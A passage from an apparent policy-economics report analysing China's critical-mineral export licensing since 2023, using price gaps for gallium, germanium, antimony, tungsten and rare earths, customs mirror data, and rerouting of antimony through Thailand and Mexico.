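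| Resale prices in a refused market fall when licensed goods begin to arrive there in quantity. | Prices stay high despite large licensed deliveries, with no rise in demand. |
| Buyers hold more months of supply when a good keeps its value and running out would stop production. | Buyers hold equally large stocks of goods that age quickly. |
| Buyers with general licences hold smaller stocks than similar buyers who need approval for each shipment. | The two groups hold similar stocks. |
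| Small buyers lose direct access more often than large ones and turn to distributors. | Access does not vary with the size of the order. |

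## Price records: controlled minerals inside and outside China since 2023

If licences hold exports below demand, a metal should cost more outside China than inside. Testing this requires prices from inside and outside China for the same metal on the same day. Public exchanges publish both prices for copper, but most minor metals are sold in private deals, and a few specialist agencies collect the prices.

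### How agencies price a metal that rarely trades

Reporters at Argus, Fastmarkets, Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) and similar agencies ask producers, traders and users about recent deals, bids and offers, then publish a price range for each specification. For example, Fastmarkets' *Gallium 99.99% Ga min, in-whs Rotterdam, $/kg* is a twice-weekly price for metal of at least 99.99% purity in a Rotterdam warehouse. Fastmarkets' separate US series, *Gallium 99.99%, ddp US $/kg*, began only in May 2026.

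One sale can move such a range. On 19 June 2026 a buyer paid $2,925 a kilogram for gallium to supply Japan's electronics industry, and Fastmarkets raised the top of its Rotterdam range from $2,650 to $2,925, according to *Γάλλιο* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The bottom stayed at $2,250, so the midpoint rose by nearly 6%.

Hidden stock also makes prices harder to assess. Chi Hin Ling, who heads Argus's metals pricing in Asia, told Bloomberg that a market can look thin until somebody mentions having 100 tonnes in a warehouse, for sale at $1 million a tonne. *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) repeats the remark in discussing yttrium, a rare earth used in jet-engine coatings. A hundred tonnes of yttrium oxide is about two months of Japan's imports from China at the September 2025 rate.

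The price gap between China and other countries also varies by grade. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares wholesale prices abroad with retail prices in China. The foreign price of low-purity gallium rose above the Chinese price after July 2023, while the two prices for high-purity gallium stayed close. A gap in only the cheaper grade is consistent with China's position in the market, since it makes nearly all of the world's low-purity gallium but does not dominate refining to high purity.

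Customs unit values cover every declared shipment, so they do not depend on an agency's judgement. But they mix prices from old and new contracts, and they leave out freight and foreign dealers' margins.

### Why the two gallium records disagree

*China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, compares Argus's spot prices, which are for prompt delivery, with Chinese customs data. The European spot price of gallium rose 365% from just before the July 2023 announcement to its peak. But the average unit value of China's raw gallium exports was 19% lower in January 2024–October 2025 than in January 2022–June 2023, so China was apparently charging less for gallium even though it was exporting a third as much.

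Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a peak with an average. Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China’s germanium, gallium, graphite export controls* (2024) gives a Rotterdam price of $250–265 a kilogram on 30 June 2023 and $500–600 in July 2024. The price had therefore roughly doubled a year after the announcement, and the steepest increases came later.

By then China was exporting hardly any raw gallium, and a unit value covers only metal that ships. Suppose an exporter sends 900 kilograms under an old contract at $250 per kilogram and 100 kilograms at a spot price of $300. The unit value is $255. If the spot price abroad then jumps to $1,000 but officials license only the contract order, the unit value falls to $250, even though a buyer without a contract now pays more than three times as much.

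Export unit values also seem to follow prices inside China more closely than prices in Europe. Gallium's Chinese spot price rose only a little and later declined. Germanium and antymony prices rose inside China, and so did their export unit values. If the customs figures are right, much of what European gallium users paid above the Chinese price went to dealers, owners of old stock or others besides the Chinese exporter. But exporters could have understated their invoices, which would make the customs figures too low.

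By 2026, at least one Chinese company was receiving the premium paid outside China. SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026) reports that the company said it was exporting 99.9999% pure gallium in bulk for more than $2,300 a kilogram. European spot deals were at about $2,350.

Wachtmeister finds the gap between Chinese and European gallium prices hard to explain, given that China produces about 95% of the metal. He suggests that small trade volumes, Western stockpiling, a preference for non-Chinese metal and higher transport costs all contributed. The licensing rules are a more direct explanation. Normally, traders would buy gallium in China, store it in Rotterdam and sell it to the highest bidder until the two prices converged. But Fastmarkets' *China’s gallium export control continues to squeeze market, despite higher December exports* reports, citing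 market participants, that the end-use declaration effectively stops foreign traders from buying Chinese gallium for stock.

### Five minerals before and after

Wachtmeister made the same comparison for other minerals. For gallium, germanium and graphite, the starting prices below are Fastmarkets' prices just before each announcement. The peak prices were calculated by applying Wachtmeister's percentages to those starting prices. They are approximate because the percentages for gallium and germanium come from Argus rather than Fastmarkets.

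| Mineral | Change in average export unit value | European spot price at the start | European spot price at its peak | Rise to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (raw metal) | −19% | $250–265/kg, June 2023 | About $1,200/kg | 365% |
| Germanium | +56% | $1,350–1,400/kg, June 2023 | About $6,900/kg | 400% |
| Antimony (metal) | +131% | January 2023 level | June 2025 | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide | −12% | Level before the April 2025 controls | Later in 2025 | 289% |
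| Natural graphite | −30% | $600–620/tonne, October 2023 | About $700/tonne | 15% |

The last column gives the largest price rise at any time up to late 2025, so it overstates the increase a regular buyer faced over the whole period.

The antimony figure is the most misleading measure of licensing's effect. Wachtmeister counts from January 2023, 19 months before China announced the control, and prices inside and outside China rose together in the months before the announcement. He suggests that traders may have anticipated it. By 26 November 2025 the European price had fallen to 261% above its starting level (3.6 times as high). That month, Project Blue's *The impacts of suspending the ban on Ga–Ge–Sb exports to the USA* (2025) put prices outside China at more than twice those inside. If the two prices started out equal, the Chinese price had risen by up to 80%, and only the rest of the European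 increase can count as a price gap.

Germanium prices rose in two phases. By July 2024 the metal cost $2,100–2,200 a kilogram in Rotterdam, 56% more than before the announcement, but Fastmarkets' sources attributed most of the recent increase to the Chinese market, where raw material was short and makers of infrared equipment were buying. Prices outside China followed slowly. When one Chinese exporter asked foreign customers for $1,900, they called the price "crazy". The divergence that theory predicts appeared clearly only from mid-2025, when European prices rose and Chinese prices slipped back.

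### Graphite and other licensed minerals with small gaps

China has required export licences for graphite since December 2023, but in July 2024 the European price of natural flake graphite was only about 15% higher than before China announced the control in October 2023. The price then began to fall. (Wachtmeister dates the fall to September 2023, presumably a slip for September 2024.) At Chinese ports, flake graphite fell from $540–575 a tonne in early December 2023 to $450–480 the following July. The gap between European and Chinese prices therefore widened from about $50 a tonne to about $235. Roughly half of that change came from cheaper Chinese graphite, and traders attributed part of the European rise to freight.

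Traders most often gave weak demand as the explanation. Sales of electric cars grew more slowly than battery makers had expected, and stocks were high. A European buyer told Fastmarkets demand was so poor that even Chinese licences made no difference.

Other suppliers also helped keep graphite prices down. Chinese exporters lost customers to producers elsewhere, and an African mine had sold its whole year's output. This competition cannot explain the fall in the price of spherical graphite, the processed form used in battery electrodes, because China makes 99% of it. That price fell by about 7% at Chinese ports between December 2023 and July 2024.

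Officials may also have approved most applications. A European trader said that customers now had to plan three months ahead instead of two, which suggests a delay more than a shortage. Chinese exports of most graphite products recovered. But prices alone can hardly distinguish generous licensing from weak demand, because an export limit does not affect prices when it exceeds what buyers want. Comparing prices across countries would help. China stopped shipping spherical graphite to the United States in May 2025 while South Korea and Japan kept buying, so a higher price in America than in South Korea would suggest that Chinese officials were refusing applications.

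Indium, used in display screens, is another licensed metal whose price is modestly higher outside China. China added it to the control list in February 2025, along with tungsten and three other metals. In October 2026 it cost about $885 a kilogram abroad and 5,100 yuan (roughly $700) in China, according to SMM's *Indium Market Demand Weak, Prices Decline Stepwise*. SMM described Chinese supply as stable and demand as weak.

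Tungsten prices rose steeply both inside and outside China before a large gap opened between them. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026) summarises a study by the price-data firm MetalMiner of ammonium paratungstate, the form in which most tungsten trades. From February 2025 to September 2026, its average price rose from $34.60 to $290.06 a kilogram in Rotterdam and from $28.92 to $86.02 in China. Between March and September 2026, the Rotterdam price rose 39% while the Chinese price fell 58%. These changes imply that both prices were a little over $200 in March. After 13 months of licensing, the Rotterdam price was therefore about six times its February 2025 level, and the Chinese price had risen even more.

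The gap between the Rotterdam and Chinese prices opened only in April 2026, and by October the Rotterdam price was 3.7 times the Chinese one. American tariffs explain little of the gap. In the 12 months after each of 14 tariff changes, the Western premium widened by an average of 11%, compared with 7% after ordinary days.

Neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main rare-earth ingredient in magnets, does not need an export licence. It cost $115–129 a kilogram at Chinese ports in October 2026 and $108–122 delivered to Rotterdam, according to SMM's *Prices outside China remained stable this week*. Terbium oxide, which needs a licence, cost about $1,200 at Chinese ports and at least $5,000 elsewhere. The comparison suggests that licensing caused the terbium gap, but limited supply may also have contributed, because mines and refineries outside China produce very little terbium, while they produce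 neodymium and praseodymium in quantity.

### What the gallium gap would be worth to a smuggler

No Chinese rule bars gallium sales to the Netherlands, but Chinese customs has recorded none since licensing began in August 2023. Rotterdam is therefore outside the permitted market in practice. On 12 June 2026 Fastmarkets priced gallium there at $2,000–2,650 a kilogram, and in China at 2,100–2,150 yuan, or $288–296, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. At the midpoints of the two ranges:

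Break-even loss rate = 1 − 292/2,325 = 87%

A smuggler who bought at the Chinese price and sold abroad could lose seven of every eight shipments and still recover the cost of the metal. This break-even loss rate uses the midpoints of the price ranges, and using the ends gives 85% to 89%. The rate would fall to 66% if handling cost $100 a kilogram and each seizure brought a fine of twice the metal's value. In February 2024, when gallium cost $500–550 a kilogram in Rotterdam and $299–313 in China, the break-even rate without handling costs or fines was 42%.

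These rates apply only to someone who can buy at the Chinese domestic price and get the metal out of the country. A licensed factory in Japan that pays its Chinese supplier $2,300 would earn almost nothing by reselling in Rotterdam, but one that still had a contract at $300 would gain nearly as much as the smuggler.

### Prices after the November 2025 truce

The gap between gallium prices inside and outside China widened after China suspended its ban on exporting the metal to the United States. Gallium cost about 1.7 times as much in Rotterdam as in China in February 2024 and eight times as much in June 2026. By November 2026 foreign buyers were paying 12 times the Chinese price, according to Bloomberg figures in 72news.ru's *Цены на китайские редкоземельные металлы за рубежом взлетели в десятки раз* (2026).

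Rare-earth prices inside and outside China moved even further apart. The August figures below are Fastmarkets prices from Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). The 17 November figures are from the asset manager Sprott, as cited in finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The two yttrium prices are from Argus, as cited by Kern.

| Oxide | Date in 2026 | Price per kg in Europe | Price per kg in China | Ratio |
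|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium | 27 August | $1,250–1,675 | $270–330 | 5 |
| Dysprosium | 17 November | $4,875 | About $220 | 22 |
| Terbium | 27 August | $4,200–5,000 | $1,180–1,270 | 4 |
| Terbium | 17 November | $10,500 | $944 | 11 |
| Yttrium | Early November | $1,150 | $9 | 125 |

The August and November rows come from different agencies, so part of the change may reflect differences in method. Figures from a single agency, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, moved in the same direction, with European dysprosium at 6.8 times the Chinese price at the end of June and 16.3 times at the end of September.

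The truce was unlikely to close these gaps because it left the licensing requirements for all these minerals in force. A licence could take up to 90 days, according to Project Blue, and officials could revoke it.

American prices suggest that the ban did not cause gallium's high price. In June 2026, seven months into the ban's suspension, gallium delivered to the United States cost $2,300–2,500 a kilogram, within Rotterdam's range of $2,250–2,925. Buyers in both places were competing for the same small supply outside China, so letting Americans apply for licences again could do little to lower prices unless officials also approved more exports in total.

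Project Blue expected the suspension to reduce the foreign premium on antimony, and expected Chinese germanium prices to ease. The price of germanium in China instead rose about 15% between early August and October 2026, to 27,250 yuan a kilogram. SMM's *Supply-demand pattern unchanged, germanium prices continue to consolidate on a strong note* attributes this partly to Chinese smelters moving their prices towards the much higher ones abroad. Sellers who expect to export later have a reason to keep domestic prices up, although the simple theory predicts a fall.

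*Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Kitco, found that gallium and germanium prices in September were 9 to 10 times their 2023 levels. For germanium, that implies a price outside China of more than $12,000 a kilogram, over three times the price inside China.

### How much reached finished products

Magnet prices are the closest thing to a measurement of how mineral prices affect finished products. European dysprosium oxide nearly quadrupled in price in 2025. Between April and late November, the price of one common type of rare-earth magnet rose 25% in China, and press reports in July put magnets made elsewhere about 30% above Chinese ones. If dysprosium makes up 5% of a magnet's cost, quadrupling its price adds only 15% to that cost. But neodymium prices and factory costs also affect magnet prices, so the 25% rise cannot be attributed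 to dysprosium alone.

The evidence from further down the supply chain is mostly anecdotal. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use over 18 months, turned to Western suppliers and raised its prices, though it did not say by how much. Many of its customers would pay the current price, but its problem was finding the metal.

American gallium users paid sharply higher import prices, but Takshashila found that reported US consumption held steady from 2023 to 2025. It concludes that the controls raised costs but did not cause an industrial shortage. It draws the same conclusion for germanium, but on weaker evidence, because the US Geological Survey does not publish annual germanium consumption and Takshashila inferred it from trade, recycling and stocks.

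S&P Global's estimates in the Reuters report imply that users outside China need about 700 tonnes of gallium a year. If all of them paid the June 2026 Rotterdam price instead of the Chinese one, the extra cost would be about $1.4 billion a year, spread across the makers of phones, radars, LEDs and power electronics. This is a rough upper limit, because many users pay less under contracts.

Rare earths are a similarly small expense. Aguilar and colleagues estimate the world market at around $5 billion and judge that the 2025 controls were too brief to affect inflation or output noticeably. But the April 2025 licence requirements are still in force, and dysprosium, terbium and yttrium cost far more outside China in late 2026 than in 2025.

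### Licensing, demand, stockpiling and speculation

Comparing prices inside and outside China filters out demand changes that affect both markets equally. In March 2026, someone looking only at tungsten prices outside China could have blamed export licences for a sixfold rise that Chinese buyers also faced. The gap between the two prices can still reflect changes in only one market. Fastmarkets' sources attributed the early gallium gap partly to weak demand in China, and tungsten's gap opened as the Chinese price collapsed.

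Licensing and foreign demand also amplify each other's effects on prices. S&P Global expects gallium demand to grow by about 12% a year to 2030, partly because of AI data centres. If China's export limit is fixed, growth in foreign demand raises only the price outside China, and there is no correct way to split that increase between licensing and demand.

Stockpiling is partly a result of licensing. Traders who built up stocks in 2023 helped to push gallium prices higher, and some customers of Edmund Optics, an American firm, now buy germanium before they have finished designing the product it will go into. But some buyers are also preparing for 1 January 2027, when the Pentagon will be barred from buying rare-earth magnets that contain material mined or processed in China. Market participants told Fastmarkets that American buyers were paying more for dysprosium and terbium ahead of that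 date. Under this rule, defence suppliers need non-Chinese metal even if Beijing licenses every shipment. Part of the late-2026 gap between prices inside and outside China may therefore be a premium for non-Chinese metal.

Speculation can affect prices inside or outside China. Argus reported that Chinese gallium and germanium prices rose in line with higher contract prices on Zhonglianjin, a trading platform, after it launched July contracts for both metals. In Europe in 2024, owners of gallium held out for high prices because some had bought near the peak and feared that one low-priced sale would start a wider fall in prices. Keeping metal off the market raises the price by the same amount whether a trader is waiting for a profit or a manufacturer is keeping a reserve.

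The ratio of European to Chinese dysprosium prices more than doubled between June and September 2026, although China's published licensing rules for the metal did not change. The cause is also unclear here. Chinese officials may have approved fewer exports, or American arms suppliers may have bid more for the remaining supply. Chinese customs data show no dysprosium oxide going to Japan in 2026, which suggests tight licensing of exports to Japan, but Japan was already receiving none before the summer price jump.

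## Customs records: how mineral shipments fell, recovered and changed route

Shipment quantities help to show whether Chinese officials approved less dysprosium for export in the summer of 2026 or foreign buyers bid more for it, because only the first would reduce shipments. Prices alone could not distinguish between the two. Customs offices in both the exporting and importing countries record quantities, but their records often disagree.

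### Comparing both ends of a shipment

China began licensing seven rare earths in April 2025. Aguilar and colleagues report that average rare-earth trade in April and May was 69% below its 2024 level in Chinese export data, but only 37% below it in US import data. These figures measure the value of trade in rare-earth metals, compounds and magnets.

If China and the United States had each recorded $100 of this trade a month in 2024, China would have recorded $31 a month in April and May 2025 and the United States $63. The $32 difference means that about half of US imports had no matching Chinese export in the same two months.

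Shipping time could explain nearly all of that $32 gap without any smuggled magnets. If goods take a month to cross the Pacific, they appear in American records a month late. The April imports would have left China in March, before licensing began, when trade was still $100, and the May imports would have left in April, when it had dropped to $31. American imports would then average $65.50 over the two months, a fall of 34%. This calculation assumes that exports dropped at once and stayed at $31. If shipping time is the cause, the gap should reverse when Chinese exports recover, because American imports would also rise a month late.

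A gap that lasts longer needs another explanation. Some of the possible causes are innocent and others involve evasion.

| Cause | Innocent? | Effect on the records | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping time | Yes | Imports stay high for weeks after exports fall | Compare periods of six months or more |
| Destination and origin | Yes | China records a sale to a Dutch dealer as an export to the Netherlands; if the dealer resells to Texas, US customs records an import from China | Add up China's exports to all countries |
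| Old stock abroad | Yes | Chinese metal reaches America from a foreign warehouse long after it left China | Look for falling stocks in trading hubs |
| Product codes | Yes | Countries share codes only to six digits and may class the same product differently | Compare broader groups of products |
| False product name | No | The exporter declares a cheap metal and the importer declares gallium | Search for unusual exports of the cheap metal |
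| False destination | No | A third country's imports from China and exports to America rise together | Compare them with its own production and use |
| False value | No | Values disagree more than weights do | Compare weights |

Freight costs also make import values higher than export values in many countries' records. But a constant difference does not affect percentage changes, so it cannot explain the gap between 69% and 37%.

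Early buying can add to a gap without any wrongdoing. Pintle and Khan (2026), of the data company S&P Global, report that American buyers stocked up on critical minerals in the second quarter of 2025 because they feared a tariff. Some of these purchases could have been Chinese material already stored in other countries.

Product codes can mislead even when traders declare shipments honestly. The United States appears to have a trade surplus with China in rare-earth compounds, but the same broad code can cover both low-purity mixtures and separated, high-purity oxides. Aguilar and colleagues explain that US exports are mostly the mixtures, while American manufacturers depend on China for the oxides, which magnets require.

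Mirror statistics work fairly well for tracking evasion of China's mineral controls, because American law does not forbid buying Chinese gallium or antimony. A smuggler has to deceive Chinese customs, but the American importer has little reason to misname the metal. Tariffs may still give the importer a reason to misstate its origin. If both parties give the same false name for the metal, their records will match and the comparison will not reveal the smuggling.

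### Exports by mineral

Wachtmeister compared China's average monthly exports before and after each control, using Chinese customs data to October 2025. "Unwrought" metal is in basic forms such as ingots, and "wrought" metal has been processed further.

| Good | Change in export volume | Buyers whose recorded supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought | −66% | US, Netherlands |
| Gallium, wrought | −4% | US, Netherlands |
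| Germanium, wrought | −60% | US, Netherlands |
| Antimony, unwrought | −94% | US and almost all of Europe |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | US, India |
| Natural flake graphite | +2% | India |
| Artificial graphite | +19% | None of the main buyers |
| Spherical graphite | −19% | US, from May 2025 |
| Coated spherical graphite | −17% | None completely; US near zero from April 2025 |
| Rare-earth magnets | +25% | None of the main buyers |
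| Dysprosium oxide | −29% | US, Germany, Netherlands |
| Yttrium oxide | −50% | US, Germany, Netherlands |

These averages leave out the first months after each control, when trade was most disturbed. Wachtmeister excluded six months for gallium and germanium, five for graphite, four for antimony and three for rare earths. This makes sense for measuring lasting effects, but it hides the initial halt. Magnet exports fell by 73% in May 2025, yet the table shows an increase of 25% because the comparison starts after exports had recovered. The rare-earth figures also cover only about four months of trade.

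Chinese shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States stopped in August 2023, when China began requiring export licenses. For American buyers, the requirement had the effect of a ban 16 months before Beijing announced one. Customs data do not show whether officials refused applications or exporters did not apply because they expected refusals.

China restricted raw metal more than processed metal. In several months of 2025, it exported little or no unwrought gallium but kept shipping wrought gallium to Japan and Germany. Wachtmeister suggests Beijing may want more of the processing to take place in China. Officials can also trace a processed product to its final use more easily than an ingot.

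Some changes of route suggest that earlier trade had passed through intermediaries. Hong Kong imported a relatively large amount of Chinese germanium until licensing began. Wachtmeister thinks that traders there may have been selling it on to countries that China now refused to supply. Belgium bought much more Chinese germanium after August 2023 but imported none from May 2025. Umicore, a large germanium refiner, is based there, so the increase may have been for ordinary processing.

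Graphite buyers used their six weeks' notice of licensing to buy early. Exports of several graphite products rose in November 2023, the last month before licensing began, then fell and recovered within months, as theory predicts. Indonesia became a large importer of spherical graphite at the end of 2024, a few months before direct shipments to the United States stopped. This timing is consistent with either rerouting or a growing Indonesian battery industry, and Wachtmeister's data do not track the graphite beyond Indonesia.

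Antimony shipments have recovered least. China exported 327 tonnes of antimony ingots in the first ten months of 2025, 90% less than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China Jails Critical Mineral Smugglers for Up to 12 years* (2025). Exports of antimony oxides briefly returned to about half their old level, then dropped to almost nothing from May 2025.

### Six months after the truce

President Trump and President Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) uses Chinese customs data to track rare-earth exports over the following six months. It compares November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in each of the four previous years, which removes seasonal patterns such as the slowdown around Chinese New Year. For each product and destination, Evenett sets the average of the four earlier periods at 100, so an index of 125 means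 exports were 25% above average. He treats a result as unusual only if it is above the highest or below the lowest of those four periods.

A long run of data matters because rare-earth metals ship in irregular batches. China exported none of one metal in 23 of the 62 months that Evenett examined. A journalist can easily mistake a month with no shipments to some country for a cut-off. Magnet exports are much steadier, so smaller changes in them are more likely to reflect a real shift in trade.

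| Destination | Magnets, million kg | Magnets, index | Neodymium metal, index | Dysprosium metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 33.2 | 125 | 131 | Index 483 (11,640 kg) |
| European Union | 14.1 | 136 | 103 | Index 8,163 (1,000 kg) |
| ASEAN countries | 4.59 | 122 | 475 | 3,500 kg, none before |
| South Korea | 3.69 | 129 | 95 | 5,105 kg, almost none before |
| United States | 3.06 | 91 | 0 | None |
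| Japan | 1.40 | 150 | 86 | Index 113 |
| United Kingdom | 0.31 | 96 | 3,200 | None |

China exported more magnets worldwide than in any of the four earlier periods, and its total exports of each metal were within or above their earlier range. The United States was the only destination that received less than its average amount of every metal. It received no neodymium, dysprosium, terbium, cerium or yttrium metal, and its imports of mixed and alloyed metals were 60% below average.

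The American figures are less dramatic than they look, because four of the five metals that the United States did not receive had also not been shipped there in at least one earlier period. The exception is yttrium, of which China had always sent at least 1,000 kg. Magnets matter far more commercially, and shipments of them were 9% below the average and 4% below the lowest earlier period. Evenett raises the possibility that Beijing was punishing Washington for the trade war, but tariffs, weaker orders or the move by American arms suppliers to non-Chinese magnets could each produce a decline of that size.

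Very large index values usually reflect tiny starting quantities. The European Union's index of 8,163 for dysprosium metal means that it bought one tonne instead of the usual 12 kg. South Korea and the ASEAN countries of south-east Asia had bought almost no dysprosium metal before, but they took nearly three-quarters of China's exports and accounted for over 90% of the worldwide increase.

Evenett writes in his summary that shipments of every product to Japan and South Korea were within or above their earlier range, but his detailed results include two exceptions. Japan's imports of mixed and alloyed metals were 6% below their previous low, and South Korea's imports of minor rare-earth metals were slightly below their previous low. Neither exception changes his main conclusion that China was not starving either country of metals or magnets.

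A six-month import total can hide a short interruption in supply. Aguilar and colleagues report that Chinese restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan in early 2026 caused local price spikes and forced large carmakers to pause production. Yet Japan's magnet imports over the six months were 50% above average. A factory that runs out of one type of magnet has to stop, even if the country receives plenty of other magnets later.

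### Why oxides fell while magnets rose

Evenett's and Wachtmeister's findings seem to conflict because the two counted different dysprosium products over different periods. Evenett found almost five times the usual exports of dysprosium, counting metals and finished magnets but not oxides or other compounds. Wachtmeister found a fall of 29%, counting the oxide, a powder that refiners produce first and other plants turn into metal, then alloy, then magnets. Wachtmeister's data end in October 2025, just before Evenett's begin.

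China can therefore export more dysprosium even while it exports less oxide. In one case from 2026, Chinese customs found that a batch of magnets contained 1.2% dysprosium. If a tenth of the 33.2 million kg of magnets in Evenett's data had that content, they would have contained about 40 tonnes of dysprosium, more than three times the amount exported as metal. The true share is unknown, but even a low one would make magnets an important export route for dysprosium.

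The same controls can affect buyers of magnets and buyers of oxides in opposite ways. A German carmaker that imports finished magnets had a better supply after the truce than before the controls. A European company that makes its own magnets from Chinese oxide might have received no oxide, and one that needs yttrium oxide for coatings cannot use a magnet instead. This difference between products explains how Japan could receive dysprosium metal in the period Evenett studied, although Chinese customs recorded no dysprosium oxide going there in 2026. It also explains how oxides can have large price gaps while magnet exports are at record levels.

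China's neodymium exports to ASEAN countries rose from an average of 20 tonnes to 95 tonnes while its direct shipments to the United States stopped. New magnet factories in the region could explain the increase, as could resale to buyers whom China refuses to supply. Evenett measured only what left China, so his figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Antimony through Thailand and Mexico

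The best-documented change of route involves antimony. China banned antimony exports to the United States on 3 December 2024. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, about as much as in the previous three years combined, according to *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg.

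Thailand and Mexico were not obvious sources of antimony. Both mine little of it and have one smelter each, and the Mexican smelter reopened only in April 2025. Both were among the top three markets for Chinese antimony exports in the first five months of 2025, though neither had ranked in the top ten in 2023.

Reuters also examined 36 bills of lading, the receipts carriers issue for cargo. These receipts covered at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products that Thai Unipet Industries shipped to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. Thai Unipet is a subsidiary of Youngsun Chemicals, a Chinese antimony producer. The Texan buyer, Youngsun & Essen, had imported most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban.

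The shipping records show the seller, the buyer, the cargo and the ports, but not where the antimony came from. They contain no direct evidence of transshipment, and the companies did not answer Reuters' questions about the shipments. But two executives at American companies told Reuters that they had recently obtained restricted minerals from China, and the head of the shipment-vetting company Publican saw clear evidence of rerouting in the trade data, though he said such data cannot identify the companies responsible.

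Chinese oxide might have passed through Thailand unchanged, which would have broken China's ban on sending it to America through other countries. A Thai plant might instead have made the oxide from Chinese metal. Wachtmeister found that Thailand was one of only three countries still receiving unwrought antimony from China. Or the plant might have used non-Chinese ore, which would make the sale ordinary trade.

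The ore explanation has some support. SunSirs' *China's Major Antimony Products Trade Sees Dual Decline in Imports and Exports* reports that China imported about 2,358 tonnes of antimony ore and concentrate from Thailand in 2025, down 83.6%. That implies a fall of some 12,000 tonnes from about 14,400 in 2024, and the missing ore either went elsewhere or was not mined. It would have needed a grade of about 27% to supply the roughly 3,200 tonnes of antimony in the oxides that reached America, assuming they were mostly trioxide. But the ore figures cover all of 2025, and American imports had already surged by April. The 2024 figure also seems too much for Thailand's small mining industry, unless much of the ore came from a neighbouring country.

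Thailand's new rank among China's customers is limited evidence that the oxide came from China, because Chinese antimony exports had collapsed and a country could enter the top three with a modest tonnage. If China's recorded exports to Thailand were much smaller than Thailand's exports to America, then ore, old stock or undeclared shipments must have made up the difference. Even so, the corporate link and the speed of the surge make it most likely that at least part of the oxide came from China.

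Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kg of gallium a month from China, in packages sent under false labels through another Asian country. At that rate, his small company would receive 2.4 tonnes a year that China's export records do not list as gallium. He wanted 500 kg a month, but larger shipments risked attracting attention and Chinese logistics companies were very cautious. His account fits the theory that smuggling becomes more expensive as it grows.

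### How American gallium use held up

American gallium consumption held steady even though direct shipments from China had stopped. The Takshashila Institution concludes that China did not gain lasting leverage, because American companies switched suppliers and expanded production at home.

US gallium imports changed more than consumption did. Most of the imported gallium arrives in wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 163 tonnes in 2023 and 110 tonnes in 2025, while imports of gallium metal more than tripled by weight in 2025. Takshashila attributes the shift to American companies buying more metal and making more of their own wafers.

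Licensing cannot account for all of the fall in wafer imports. Licences became compulsory on 1 August 2023. At the 2022 rate, the United States would have imported about 247 tonnes from January to July, but it imported only 163 tonnes in the whole year, so the decline must have begun before August. China had also supplied less than 5% of these wafers, or around 20 tonnes a year if its share by weight was similar, so losing all of them would explain only a small part of the drop. Either American demand for imported wafers weakened or producers in other countries sent fewer, perhaps because they were short of Chinese gallium.

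American importers did switch sources, but they started before the controls. China provided over half of American gallium metal imports in 2016–19 and about 18% in 2021–24, with Canada, Japan and Germany supplying more. Takshashila attributes the recovery of metal imports in 2024 partly to Chinese suppliers obtaining licences. But Wachtmeister's Chinese data contain no gallium metal shipments to the United States that year, so the metal probably came from other countries or by indirect routes.

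Buyers who get gallium from Japan or Germany still depend on China, because refiners there rely on Chinese low-purity gallium. If China stopped supplying a Japanese refiner, the refiner's American customers would run short once stocks and recycled metal ran out. Takshashila treats a lower Chinese share of direct imports as diversification, which overstates how much safer the supply has become.

Rerouting probably mattered too. Aguilar and colleagues, citing earlier research, call trade through third countries a key factor in preserving American consumption. Takshashila mentions smuggling and leakage in its conclusion but does not estimate their size. Customs records look much the same whether a company in a third country legally processes Chinese gallium and sells the product to America or a trader merely changes the label.

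American imports of germanium metal averaged 13.5 tonnes in 2021–22, rose to 22 tonnes in 2023 and 21 tonnes in 2024, and then fell by about two-thirds in 2025. The United States appears to have built up stocks and then used them. Imports of germanium dioxide rose to 17 tonnes in 2025, the most since 2021, with nearly all American imports of it coming from Belgium and Canada. Gallium stocks are harder to assess. Gallium imports surged in 2025 while American companies' consumption barely changed, so the companies may have been adding to their stocks.

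The steady consumption figures support Takshashila's claim that the controls caused no general shortage, but they cannot show how much gallium American industry would have used at lower prices, or how long it could have coped if China had also cut off the refiners that supply it.

### China's campaign against smuggling

China began a campaign against mineral smuggling in May 2025, while antimony was still arriving in America through Thailand. The Commerce Ministry accused unnamed foreign organisations of having "colluded with domestic lawbreakers". Officials from several ministries met repeatedly between May and July. At one meeting the Commerce Ministry acknowledged that smuggling continued and that false declarations and third-country routes were becoming harder to detect, according to TRT World's *China to tighten control on mineral smuggling over security fears*.

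A June 2025 customs rule made it easier to stop doubtful cargo. If an exporter presents no licence but customs officers suspect that the goods are on the control list, they can issue a formal query. The exporter then has seven working days to prove that the goods are not controlled, and customs holds the cargo until it does, according to Mondaq's *海关法领域2025年政策回顾与2026年展望*. The rule shifts the burden of proof to exporters, so it will also delay some lawful shipments.

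Penalties range from fines and export bans to long prison sentences. James Hsiao, a partner at the law firm White & Case, told Reuters that the laws cover Chinese companies even when a transaction takes place abroad. Prosecutors can also charge a seller that did too little to identify the final user.

| Case | Goods | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling group, November 2023 to February 2025 | More than 325 tonnes of gallium, germanium, antimony and their compounds, worth 146 million yuan | 17 years in prison and a 6 million yuan fine for the leader |
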